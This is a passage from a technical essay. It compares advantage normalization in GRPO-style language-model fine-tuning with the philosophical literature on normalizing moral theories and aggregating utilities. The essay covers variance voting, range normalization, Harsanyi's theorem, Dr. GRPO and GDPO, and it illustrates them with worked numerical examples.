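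A more serious difficulty is that there are other ways to measure distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, the nearest uniform function sits at the median, and equal say means an equal average deviation from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the nearest uniform function is halfway between the best and worst values, the distance is half the range, and equal say leads to range normalization. These two measures are the ends of an infinite family, with Euclidean distance between them. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors favour the Euclidean measure because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that it is not obviously the right one.

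### The power to change a decision

Their other argument uses an idea from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the outcome if every way the others might vote is equally likely. Theories have probabilities instead of votes, so they ask what happens if a person gives a theory a tiny extra probability ε.

Take two options, A and B, and suppose that A is better by an amount d on the theory in question. The extra probability changes the decision only if B was ahead of A by less than about εd, once all the other theories have been counted. If small leads of every size are about equally likely, with density c, then

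chance of changing the decision ≈ c · ε · d

Averaged over all pairs of options, this chance is proportional to the mean absolute difference in value between two options. Giving theories equal voting power in this minimal sense therefore means scaling them all to the same mean absolute difference.

But winning a decision about a pinprick matters less, on a utilitarian view, than winning one about a million deaths. Power should then include how much the change is worth, which multiplies the chance by d again:

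expected gain ≈ c · ε · d²

The average squared difference between two options is twice the variance, so equal power in this sense means equal variance. (For the dosing rewards, half of all pairs differ by 8, so the average is 32, twice the variance of 16.) Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors require the gain to be measured in the same rescaled unit that the person uses to make the decision, and they prove that equalizing variance is then the only way to give theories equal power. The proof assumes that ignorance about the other theories' values is symmetric between options.

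MacAskill and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is the best choice, because both arguments support it in the form they consider most natural. They call the resulting method variance voting. In the original article, the variance is taken over all the decisions a person might face, whereas GRPO computes it separately for each prompt. The equality is also only between gains in rescaled units, so it is no evidence that two parties benefit equally in any other sense or that the stakes really are equal.

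### The case for the range

Range normalization rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Economists call it the zero-one rule, and Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, trace it to 1951, when Kenneth Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan. Critics object that the best option may mean more to one person than to another, as in Luce and Raiffa's example of a gamble over one dollar between a rich player and a poor one. Isbell and Segal defended the rule as a principle of fairness, arguing that society should count people's best options equally whether or not people enjoy them equally.

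Ted Lockhart applied the same rule to moral theories. In any situation, the best available action should have the same value under every theory, and so should the worst. He compared this to elections, which give each voter one vote however strongly she feels. Amartya Sen had already called the rule arbitrary when applied to people, since one could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and the sum of all their options to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart's version should equalize the distance from the worst option to the best rather than from the average to the best.

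Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents only strength of preference, the zero-one rule is the only possible way to compare utilities between people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that the standard deviation also provides a scale and needs no further information. Hausman's claim is conditional on that view of utility, and Fleurbaey and Zuber list him among the rule's critics.

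The range has better support from axioms than the standard deviation. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) is named for the rule of adding up range-normalized utilities. Dhillon and Mertens prove that no other rule satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for collective choice. Arrow required society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part that makes society ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another.

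Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation from closely related axioms. They start from a weighted sum of range-normalized utilities, in which a person's weight could depend on everyone's preferences. One axiom requires that the rate at which society trades one person's gains against another's depend only on those two people's preferences, so each person's weight can depend only on her own. Another axiom requires these rates to stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, which are options that everyone regards as equivalent to some gamble over the remaining ones. With enough variety in preferences, this makes each person's weight a constant, and treating all people alike makes the constants equal.

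Normalizing by the range satisfies the axiom about redundant options, but normalizing by the standard deviation does not. An option equivalent to a gamble cannot be better than the gamble's best outcome or worse than its worst, so adding it leaves the range unchanged. But it can change the standard deviation. Two options worth 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5, and adding one worth 5 lowers it to 4.1. Under variance voting, this addition would increase a person's influence, even though she regards the new option as equivalent to a coin toss between the other two.

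Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from a principle for resolving conflicts between two people. For each person, every option is as good as some chance of getting her best outcome and otherwise getting her worst. They measure the strength of her preference between two options by the difference between the two chances. Under this principle, if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength d and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent. In a weighted sum, this means w₁d − w₂d = 0, so the two weights are equal.

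Dividing by the range works very well for prompts with two reward levels. If the levels differ by Δ, every mixed group has a range of Δ, and dividing by it turns the centred gradient Δ∇p into ∇p, apart from the constant factor (G − 1)/G. Raising the chance of a sound dose by five percentage points then counts as much as raising the chance of the better poem by five points. With an answer checker that awards 0 or 1, every mixed group has a range of 1, so range normalization is the same as centring. Range normalization removes an arbitrary unit without adding the extra weight that standardization puts on very easy and very hard prompts. This is an argument for using the range if the only purpose is to stop large numbers from dominating.

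Karni and Weymark give everyone an equal range, treating people as having the same capacity for wellbeing. Following the economist Lionel Robbins, they regard this as an ethical postulate rather than a fact about people. They admit a weakness that Arrow had also raised. If a new option becomes one person's favourite, the gaps between her other options shrink when her range is rescaled, and this may reverse society's ranking of two of the original options.

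A sampled group can show the same effect. Suppose a trainer samples 64 poems, half worth 5.0 and half worth 5.2. If a poem worth 9.2 replaces one of the better ones, the range rises from 0.2 to 4.2, so dividing by the range shrinks the difference between the ordinary poems to a twenty-first of what it was before. The standard deviation rises only about fivefold.

Fleurbaey and Zuber give everyone the same marginal utility at the poverty line, so the scale depends on a point that society has chosen for a reason rather than on the extremes. The equivalent for graders would be an improvement that their developers agreed to value equally, such as replacing a useless answer with an acceptable one.

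### From the average to the best

Sepielli's alternative is to scale by the distance from the average option to the best. Armstrong, in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, interprets this distance as the utility an agent would give up elsewhere to take over a decision that would otherwise be made at random, since a random choice is worth the average and control is worth the maximum. The range is the utility the agent would give up to take over from an opponent who would choose the worst option. The mean absolute difference is the utility it would give up, on average, to get the better of two randomly drawn outcomes rather than the worse. Armstrong finds no such interpretation for the variance, because it depends on squared utilities.

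For a prompt, the random choice is a sample from the policy. The gap between the average and the best reward is then the most that training could still gain on that prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, this gap is 1 − p, where p is the policy's success rate, so the implied weight is 1/(1 − p). A prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time gets a weight of 100, and one that it solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 1.

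Sen's alternative has the opposite effect. It fixes the distance from the worst option to the average, up to a constant that depends on the number of options. If failure earns zero, that distance is the mean reward, so Sen's scale gives the same weight, 1/p, as the maximum-likelihood method in the previous section.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject scaling by the distance from the average to the best option, or from the worst to the average, because both methods can give a theory and its exact inversion different influence. A theory with a few terrible options may be the inversion of one with a few wonderful options, and the two should then have equal influence. Suppose one group of eight responses has seven correct and another has one. Scaling from the average to the best gives the first group seven times the weight of the second, and scaling from the worst to the average does the reverse.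 Scaling by the range or the standard deviation gives the two groups equal weight.

For prompts, a trainer may have a reason to break this symmetry, for instance because a rare success teaches the model something new. But that would be a reason to value some improvements more than others, and it does not follow from the principle that every prompt should have equal influence.

### Two-level rewards and outliers

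The main objection to the range is that it ignores everything between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors compare a theory that puts nearly all options at one of two levels with a theory on which most options are similar and a few are extremely good or bad. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories are scaled to the same range, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if she gave absolutism only one chance in a hundred million.

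The same contrast can arise between two groups of rewards. In one, half the responses earn 0 and half earn 10. In the other, one earns 0, one earns 10 and six earn 5.

| Quantity made equal | 0,0,0,0,10,10,10,10 | 0,5,5,5,5,5,5,10 | Weight of the second group relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Average to best | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Mean absolute difference | 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
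| Mean deviation from the median | 5 | 1.25 | 4 |

After centring and division by the range, all eight responses in the first group have advantages of +0.5 or −0.5. In the second group, two responses have advantages of that size and the other six have advantages of zero. Standardization gives ±1 to every response in the first group and ±2 to the two extreme responses in the second, which doubles the second group's weight relative to the first. The sum of the squared advantages is then 8 in both groups. Dividing by the mean absolute deviation from the median gives the two extreme responses ±4, which equalizes the sum of the absolute advantages instead.

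Range normalization therefore favours graders that use only the ends of their scale. An answer checker always does this, while a reward model may give most responses middling scores. A team could even gain influence by rounding its scores to 0 or 10, as Merrill's voter did with her ballot under plain addition. Standardization would cancel the resulting increase in the scores' overall size.

In small groups, however, this can't be nearly as severe as it is in Sophie's case. For a given range, the spread is largest when half the rewards are at each end, and smallest when one reward is at each end and the rest are in the middle. The two groups in the table are these extremes. The ratio between their spreads is √(G/2), which is 2 for groups of eight and 5.7 for groups of 64. Sophie's problem arises because her utilitarian theory includes catastrophes that never come up in her life. A trainer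 who takes the range from sampled responses leaves out extremes that the policy never produces. The objection remains, but for groups of eight it concerns a factor of at most two, whereas both methods remove the factor of 40 between the dosing prompt and the poem.

### Which responses count, and how often

The standard deviation depends on how many times each value occurs, which causes a problem that the range avoids. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories and four options. The values are 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on the other, and both have a variance of 54. Splitting the fourth option into two that differ in no morally relevant way raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence to the first.

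They solve this by giving each option a size, called a measure, with all the sizes adding up to 1. Splitting an option then splits its size, so the variance stays the same. In GRPO, the measure of a response is automatically how often the policy gives it. If the policy words one answer in two ways, the two wordings together count as much as the single answer would, so the spread in large groups doesn't change.

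But the policy's probabilities change with every update, and so does GRPO's measure of spread. That is why the dosing prompt's weight rose in the previous section as dangerous answers became rare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against a measure that changes with a person's own decisions. They would use her prior probabilities, from before she learned or decided anything, so that the comparison between theories stays fixed. A trainer could likewise keep the measure fixed by calculating each prompt's spread once, under the reference policy, and using that number throughout training.

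### What the prompts would be voting on

GRPO also differs from variance voting in that its prompts have no responses in common. Moral theories rank the same options, and voters rate the same candidates, but a poem is not a possible answer to a question about a dose. If prompts count as voters at all, the options they share are possible changes to the model's parameters. Variance voting would then equalize how much each prompt's expected reward varies across those changes, whereas GRPO equalizes the spread of each prompt's rewards across responses.

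A small step δ changes the expected reward on prompt x by about ∇Jₓ · δ. If the step has a fixed length and is equally likely to point in any direction, the standard deviation of this change is proportional to the length of the gradient ∇Jₓ. A trainer who wanted to give every prompt equal influence on the next step would therefore divide each prompt's gradient by its length.

Standardization does not give every prompt equal influence. Under the previous section's assumptions, the standardized gradient is still about five times as long at a success rate of 50% as at 1%. With right-or-wrong rewards, making the two equally long would require dividing by the variance p(1 − p) instead of its square root. This would give a weight of 101 to a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time and 4 to one that it solves 50% of the time.

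Few trainers would want that, because the most heavily weighted prompts would be those where a small group of samples provides the least information. But it shows that the two arguments for variance, even if sound, do not lead to the GRPO formula. The only part of the case for standardization that carries over is the requirement that the result not depend on a grader's choice of unit, and range normalization also meets that requirement.

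### Whether one can be unfair to a prompt

Equal say sounds like a requirement of fairness, but it is not obvious that anything but a person can be treated unfairly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this doubt about theories. A person can give a theory too little credence, but she does not wrong it if her calculation favors another theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a situation, the calculation should presumably reflect that.

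They grant that giving theories equal influence may have no bearing on how the theories really compare, though they disagree among themselves about this. They defend it for the other two aims, preventing fanatical theories from deciding everything and reaching a decision when no comparison exists. MacAskill and colleagues add that if there is no fact about how two theories compare, it makes no sense to say that the stakes are generally higher on one of them. In that case, rescaling cannot misrepresent the stakes, and the only concern is to avoid favouring one theory arbitrarily.

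This reply is convincing for theories because they are rival answers to one question, and a person who does not know which is correct has reason to stay neutral between them. Two prompts are not rivals in this way, since a sound dose and a good poem can both be worth having and a trainer does not have to find out which prompt is true. If one grader scored both, its scores also compare responses across the two prompts, and giving the prompts equal influence can misrepresent that comparison.

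The worry about fanaticism carries over better. A faulty reward model might give one response a score of 10,000, and with centring alone, that prompt would outweigh the rest of the batch. This is a reason to shrink very large advantages, but standardization also enlarges small ones, such as the poem's. Dividing by σ only when it exceeds 1 would limit the effect of the faulty score and leave the poem's weight at 1, although choosing that threshold again requires a unit that the prompts share.

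Equal influence applies more naturally to the people or graders behind the rewards than to prompts. If the scores record how satisfied different users were, fairness is owed to the users, and giving every prompt the same influence would be unfair because a user who contributed fifty prompts would have fifty times the influence of a user who contributed one. If the scores come from unrelated graders with no common unit, a trainer could give each grader its own divisor and use it for all the prompts that grader scores. With a divisor of 0.5 for the mathematics checker and 10 for the essay model, neither would dominate just because of its units. An essay prompt with a spread of 2 would still have advantages only a fifth as large as those of an essay prompt with a spread of 10.

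## Keeping the reward's own unit

If one grader scores every prompt on a single scale, the rewards already share a unit. The natural aim is then to maximize expected reward over the prompts that the model will receive in use. A prompt counts for more if it comes up more often or if more points depend on the response.

Suppose training raises the chance of the better response by five percentage points on both example prompts. Expected reward then rises by 0.4 points on the dosing prompt, where the gap between responses is 8 points, and by 0.01 points on the poem. If users ask for 99 poems for every dose, the poems contribute more in total, 0.99 points per hundred prompts against 0.4. On this view, each occurrence of a prompt counts in proportion to what is at stake, so a high-stakes prompt does not automatically dominate.

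Dividing by the spread σ has the same effect as changing how often each prompt appears in training. If rewards have a spread of 4 on the dosing prompt and 0.1 on the poem prompt, the standardized update points in the same direction as a centred update on a training set with 40 copies of the poem prompt for each copy of the dosing prompt. A trainer who would not build that training set needs another reason to divide by σ.

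### The case for Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* bases its argument for Dr. GRPO on the expected reward over a set of questions. It differentiates this objective and subtracts a baseline to reduce noise. With the group's mean reward as the baseline, a response's advantage is its reward minus that mean. The standard deviation does not appear in the derivation, so the paper concludes that it does not belong in the training rule. Dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, which the paper calls a question-level difficulty bias.

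*What Broke & Why* makes the same complaint less formally. It argues that a group split seven to one has a tiny standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages on nearly decided prompts at the expense of evenly split ones, which carry more information. The effect is milder than this suggests, since division weights such a group only about 1.5 times as heavily as an evenly split one, and the evenly split group still gets the larger update.

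*Bias* here means a departure from the gradient of expected reward. *DisCO* (2025), which proposes a different training objective, uses the word differently. It argues that Dr. GRPO also has a difficulty bias, because each question's update still contains the factor p(1−p). That factor comes from differentiating the success rate p itself, as the formula for ∇p showed. Dividing each centred update by p(1−p) would remove it, but would give the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), so training would no longer maximize the success rate.

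The derivation of Dr. GRPO is correct, but it gives a reason to use the method only if the aim is to maximize expected reward. A trainer who wants prompts to have equal influence would start from a different objective.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for adding up values that does not assume they should be added. It concerns a fixed group of people and an overall ranking of *prospects*, which are gambles over outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the premises as follows.

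1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *Pareto principle*.

The conclusion is that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents the overall ranking:

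U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every weight positive.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example of dividing fruit between two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana can have a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, which means that an apple is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the overall scale, a coconut for each person is worth 0 and a banana for each is worth 1. The task is to find the overall value x of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob.

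First suppose that Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Giving Ann an apple is then exactly as good for both of them as giving her a 60% chance of a banana, so by the Pareto principle it is equally good overall. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob have an overall value of w, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob have a value of 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob have a value of 0.5v, where v is the value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.

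Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good. The first is worth x/2 and the second is worth (0.6w + 0.5v)/2. Therefore

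x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

To apply the theorem to training, we can replace people with prompts. A policy is a prospect because it gives every response a probability, and the expected reward Jₓ on prompt x replaces a person's expected utility. Suppose the trainer's ranking of policies satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and a policy that does at least as well as another on every prompt is at least as good overall. Then the trainer must be maximizing a sum w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … with fixed weights.

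The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi made this explicit only in 1992. *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists it among the premises. A real network may be unable to combine a good result on one prompt with a good result on another, but a trainer can still rank combinations of results that no network achieves. Some versions of the theorem drop this assumption, but their weights may not be unique.

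### Why the theorem does not choose the weights

The proof shows only that w and v are positive and add up to 1. Suppose there is just one treat to give, either the apple to Ann or the strawberry to Bob, and the other person gets a coconut. With equal weights, the apple wins by 0.30 to 0.25. If w is 0.3 and v is 0.7, the strawberry wins by 0.35 to 0.18, and the premises allow both answers.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that one can absorb the weights into the utility functions, leaving a plain sum, so choosing weights amounts to choosing units. A trainer who gave the dosing prompt a fixed weight of 0.25 and the poem a fixed weight of 10 would satisfy every premise of Harsanyi's theorem, as would a trainer who weighted them equally. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the reward's own unit to a rescaled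 one.

Equal weights require a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applied to prompts, it says that rewards of 9 on the dosing prompt and 5 on the poem are as good as 5 on the dosing prompt and 9 on the poem. Then

9w₁ + 5w₂ = 5w₁ + 9w₂,

so w₁ = w₂, which is the weighting that centring gives. But the principle makes sense only if 9 points mean the same on both prompts. Anyone who doubts that the rewards share a unit will reject it.

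*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds axioms that fix the weights by range. It uses an example from the economist David Pearce to show what can go wrong. Four of five children prefer option x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to option y, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has an illness that y would cure but that would be fatal under x.

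If we scale each child's utilities by the range between x and y, every child has the same influence and x wins by four to one. If we also consider conceivable outcomes in which one of the first four children dies, that child's scale runs from death to 1,001 toys, so the extra toy is worth almost nothing and y wins. One of Peitler and Schlag's two sets of axioms leads to the first scale, and the other to the second. The poem's case is like that of the first four children, because its 0.2 points fill the whole scale only if we ignore every worse outcome.

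### A trade on which the two rules disagree

Suppose both prompts start at an even split between the better and worse answer, and an update would raise the expected reward by 0.4 points on the dosing prompt and lower it by 0.02 points on the poem prompt. Dangerous doses would then fall from 50% to 45% of answers, and the better poem would fall from 50% to 40%.

| Rule | Dosing prompt | Poem | Total |
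|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | +0.4 | −0.02 | +0.38 |
| Standardization | 0.4/4 = +0.1 | −0.02/0.1 = −0.2 | −0.1 |

The update counts as an improvement under centring but as a loss under standardization. If the parameters could move only along this line, standardized training would move them the opposite way, towards more dangerous doses and slightly better poems.

This is hard to accept if one grader scored both prompts, but fixed weights of 0.25 and 10 would give the same result, so it does not yet conflict with Harsanyi's theorem. The conflict arises because the weights change with the policy, as in the earlier example where dangerous answers became rare. Once fewer than about 7% of answers were dangerous, the dosing prompt's spread would be less than 20 times the poem's, and standardization would accept a trade at the same rate, 20 points gained on the dosing prompt for each point lost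 on the poem.

Standardization therefore does not maximize any fixed weighted sum of expected rewards over a whole run. With right-or-wrong rewards, it does maximize the arcsine objective, but that objective is a nonlinear function of the success rate, so it cannot satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises.

Say the only prompt is a mathematics problem that model A never solves, model B solves half the time, and model C solves a quarter of the time. If we toss a coin to decide whether A or B answers, we get the right answer a quarter of the time, the same as with C. The arcsine objective, 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a right answer, is 0 for A, 1.57 for B and 1.05 for C. Under expected utility theory, the coin toss is worth the average for A and B, 0.79, so C ranks higher. But the coin toss and C are equally good on the only prompt, so this ranking violates the Pareto principle. Valuing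 the coin toss at 1.05 would satisfy the Pareto principle but violate expected utility theory, because the toss would no longer be worth the average of its outcomes.

The log objective fails the same test, as does any objective that is not linear in the success rate. Centring passes, and so would standardization if the trainer measured each prompt's spread once and never updated it. The only question about that version would be whether 0.25 and 10 were sensible weights.

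### Priority for prompts the model does badly on

A trainer could accept this conflict and defend curved objectives as a way of giving priority to the prompts on which the model does worst. In ethics, *prioritarianism* is the view that a gain in well-being matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate it by adding the square roots of people's well-being. The total is then about 4.5 for two people with five units each, and about 3.2 if one has ten units and the other has none.

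For people, this kind of priority is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, but only if each person's utility rises more and more slowly as her well-being increases, which also makes it bad for her to gamble with her well-being at even odds. Expected utility can't rise more and more slowly as a success rate increases, because a success rate is already a probability, and expected utility is proportional to the probability of the better outcome.

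Someone who wants priority for low success rates must therefore reject one of the premises. Greaves mentions several critics who do, including Peter Diamond, who questioned in 1967 whether the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. Diamond thought that when only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin for it could be better than giving it to one of them outright, even though only one person ends up with it either way. A trainer might similarly prefer a model that solves each of two problems half the time over one that always solves the first and never the second.

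Even if we allow this, standardization gives priority to lower success rates only up to one half, because its large-group weight, 1/√(p(1−p)), falls as the success rate p approaches one half and then rises again. Within each half of the table below, the pairs of problems have the same total expected reward.

| Success rates on two problems | Expected reward | Arcsine objective | Log objective |
|---|---|---|---|
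| 25% and 25% | 0.5 | 2.09 | −2.77 |
| 50% and 0% | 0.5 | 1.57 | −∞ |
| 75% and 75% | 1.5 | 4.19 | −0.58 |
| 100% and 50% | 1.5 | 4.71 | −0.69 |

In the first two rows, the arcsine objective is higher for the more even pair, as priority requires. In the last two rows it is higher for the less even pair, so maximizing it would mean lowering success on the problem the model does worse on to perfect the other. The log objective is higher for the more even pair in both comparisons, because its weight, 1/p, keeps falling as p rises. Priority is thus a possible argument for dividing by the mean reward, but not for dividing by the standard deviation.

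A trainer might also want to give extra weight to gains at high success rates because raising a rate from 98.5% to 99.5% removes two thirds of the remaining failures. That matters a great deal if users act on the answers without checking them. But it is a reason to value reliability on particular prompts, such as those about drug doses, and doesn't justify applying the same curve to every prompt.

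Bay and Yearick describe standardization as a modelling choice that can help with hard prompts, and it did in their simulated training run. After 150 steps on 6,000 artificial problems, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with standardization and 0.88 with centring alone.

However, each artificial problem had its own parameter, so progress on hard problems did not hurt performance on easy ones. The simulation therefore had none of the conflicts between prompts that make priority matter. Dividing by σ also at least doubles the update from every mixed group, because σ is never more than 0.5 with right-or-wrong rewards. At a given learning rate, some of the faster progress would come from these larger steps.

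With graded rewards, there is little reason to accept the priority reading, because the spread does not measure how well the model is doing. The two running prompts have mean rewards of 5 and 5.1, yet the poem gets 40 times the weight of the other prompt. A prompt whose responses all earned about 1 point would get the same weight as one whose responses all earned about 9, if their spreads were equal.

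### Does utility under risk measure value?

Harsanyi saw his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of people's well-being. Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but rejected this interpretation, and John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). The utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles, and the premises don't show that they measure how well off anyone is.

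Suppose a middling outcome for certain is as good for Ann as a coin toss between her best outcome and her worst. The middling outcome's utility is then exactly halfway between the utilities of the other two, and the theorem uses only utility. The middling outcome's well-being may also be halfway, but it may be much lower if the certainty is good enough for Ann to compensate.

Weymark adds that the weighted sum depends on which numbers we use to represent each person's preferences. Any increasing function of a person's utility, such as its cube, ranks prospects in the same order. But if we replaced the utilities with their cubes, we could no longer express the same overall ranking as a weighted sum of them. Economists use the original numbers because they simplify calculations about gambles, but that isn't evidence that the numbers measure well-being.

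Harsanyi replied that Sen's position made no practical difference. If individual and social choices both obeyed the axioms, society should still choose the policy that maximized a weighted sum of these utilities. Sen would merely refuse to call the utilities a measure of welfare, which Harsanyi saw as a way to disguise one's utilitarianism.

Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but with good reason. In her view, earlier utilitarians had no settled meaning for the claim that one gain in well-being is twice another. She compares this to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another, which could mean twice the side length, surface area or volume. Harsanyi chose one of several meanings that fitted existing usage and showed that, under that meaning, utilitarianism follows from his premises. She grants that this supports only a weighted sum.

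In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen by assuming, as he does, that there is an independent measure of well-being. They then consider an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of well-being. If this observer's ranking extends to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, and people's circumstances vary enough, the independent measure must agree with the utilities derived from gambles, up to the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who satisfies the premises must then maximize a weighted sum of well-being. Greaves objects that the argument presupposes a definite quantity of well-being, which she doubts exists. The argument also assumes that the utilitarian ranking extends to gambles in the required way, which a defender of Sen could deny.

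Harsanyi's practical reply is more persuasive in training than in ethics, because a trainer needs a ranking of policies and not a theory of well-being. But rewards usually don't come from anyone's choices between gambles, so the trainer still has to check that averaging them ranks policies correctly. Suppose one policy always gives a mediocre dosing answer, scored 5, and another gives a dangerous answer, scored 1, half the time and a sound answer, scored 9, the other half. Both have an expected reward of 5. If the trainer would much rather have the mediocre answers, the dangerous answer should score less than 1.

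Standardizing the rewards for a group of these responses would not correct the error, because it changes only the zero and the unit and so leaves the mediocre answer exactly halfway between the other two. An answer checker avoids this problem because it gives only two reward levels, with none in between to misplace. The only remaining uncertainty is how much a correct answer to one prompt is worth compared with a correct answer to another.

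## Using one scale for all prompts

Instead of giving each prompt its own divisor, a trainer can subtract each group's mean and divide all the centred rewards in the batch by one shared standard deviation. For a batch containing the dosing group and the poem group, that standard deviation is 2.83. The dosing answers get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, and the poems get +0.035 and −0.035. The dosing advantages are 40 times as large as the poem advantages, the same ratio as with centring alone. Doubling every reward would also double the divisor, leaving the advantages unchanged. Batch-wide scaling therefore removes the arbitrary unit of a single grader without changing how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

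### Narrow and broad normalization

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish two ways of normalizing moral theories, using terms from Amartya Sen. A *narrow* method rescales each theory's values separately in each decision situation. A *broad* method rescales each theory once, according to its expected spread over all the sets of options a person might face, and uses that scale in every situation.

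In fine-tuning, a prompt corresponds to a situation, the responses to the options, and a grader to a theory. Per-prompt standardization is narrow because the divisor depends only on responses to one prompt. Batch-wide scaling with one grader is approximately broad because the batch is a sample of the prompts the model might receive.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance as the measure of spread but reject the narrow form, mainly because a narrow method cannot represent one situation as having higher stakes than another. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow method gives both theories the same spread in that decision, as in every other. Per-prompt standardization likewise gives the dosing prompt and the poem the same spread of rewards.

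### How narrow methods produce cycles

Their other reason is that narrow methods can rank options in a circle. Suppose a person divides her credence among three theories, R, S and T, which rate three options as follows.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) | Expected value on these scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

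When only two options are available, every narrow method gives the better option 1 and the worse one 0 under each theory, whatever the original gap between them. The comparison then depends only on the total credence in the theories that favor each option.

1. Between A and B, theories R and T favour B, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
2. Between B and C, theories R and S favour C, so C wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
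3. Between A and C, theories S and T favour A, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The person should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices form a circle because the method discards the size of the gaps between options. Theory R rates C two points above A, while S and T rate A only one point above C. On the original scales, C beats A by 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 to 0.6 · 1 = 0.6. All three theories use the values 0, 1 and 2, so a broad method that measured spread over these three options would give them the same divisor. It would rank C first, B second and A last in every comparison.

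Andrew Sepielli had already raised this objection to Ted Lockhart's range rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues extend it to every narrow method based on a statistic such as the range or variance, though they do not think it is necessarily decisive.

### When standardization reorders responses

Standardizing a single reward cannot produce such a cycle, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the responses to a prompt. With one grader, the narrow method's only flaw is that it distorts how much is at stake in one prompt relative to another. Cycles become possible when several reward components rank the same responses differently and the trainer standardizes each component within the prompt before adding them up.

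Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose exactly this procedure for models that must satisfy several requirements at once, such as giving a correct answer within a length limit. The usual approach is to add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. GDPO instead has three steps:

1. Standardize each reward component within the prompt's group.
2. Add the standardized components for each response, multiplying them by chosen weights if some matter more.
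3. Standardize these sums across the whole batch, so that their overall size does not grow with the number of components.

GDPO aims to preserve distinctions that GRPO removes. Suppose two responses to a prompt are each scored on two right-or-wrong rewards. If one response meets neither requirement and the other meets one, their totals are 0 and 1. If the other meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO turns both pairs into −1 and +1. Before its batch-wide step, GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second.

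Centring alone also separates these cases, giving advantages of −0.5 and +0.5 in the first and −1 and +1 in the second. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that in larger groups centring produces only slightly more distinct advantage values than GRPO does. But the number of distinct values is a poor measure, because some distinctions may be wrong. If the components share a unit, responses with the same total are equally good and should have the same advantage.

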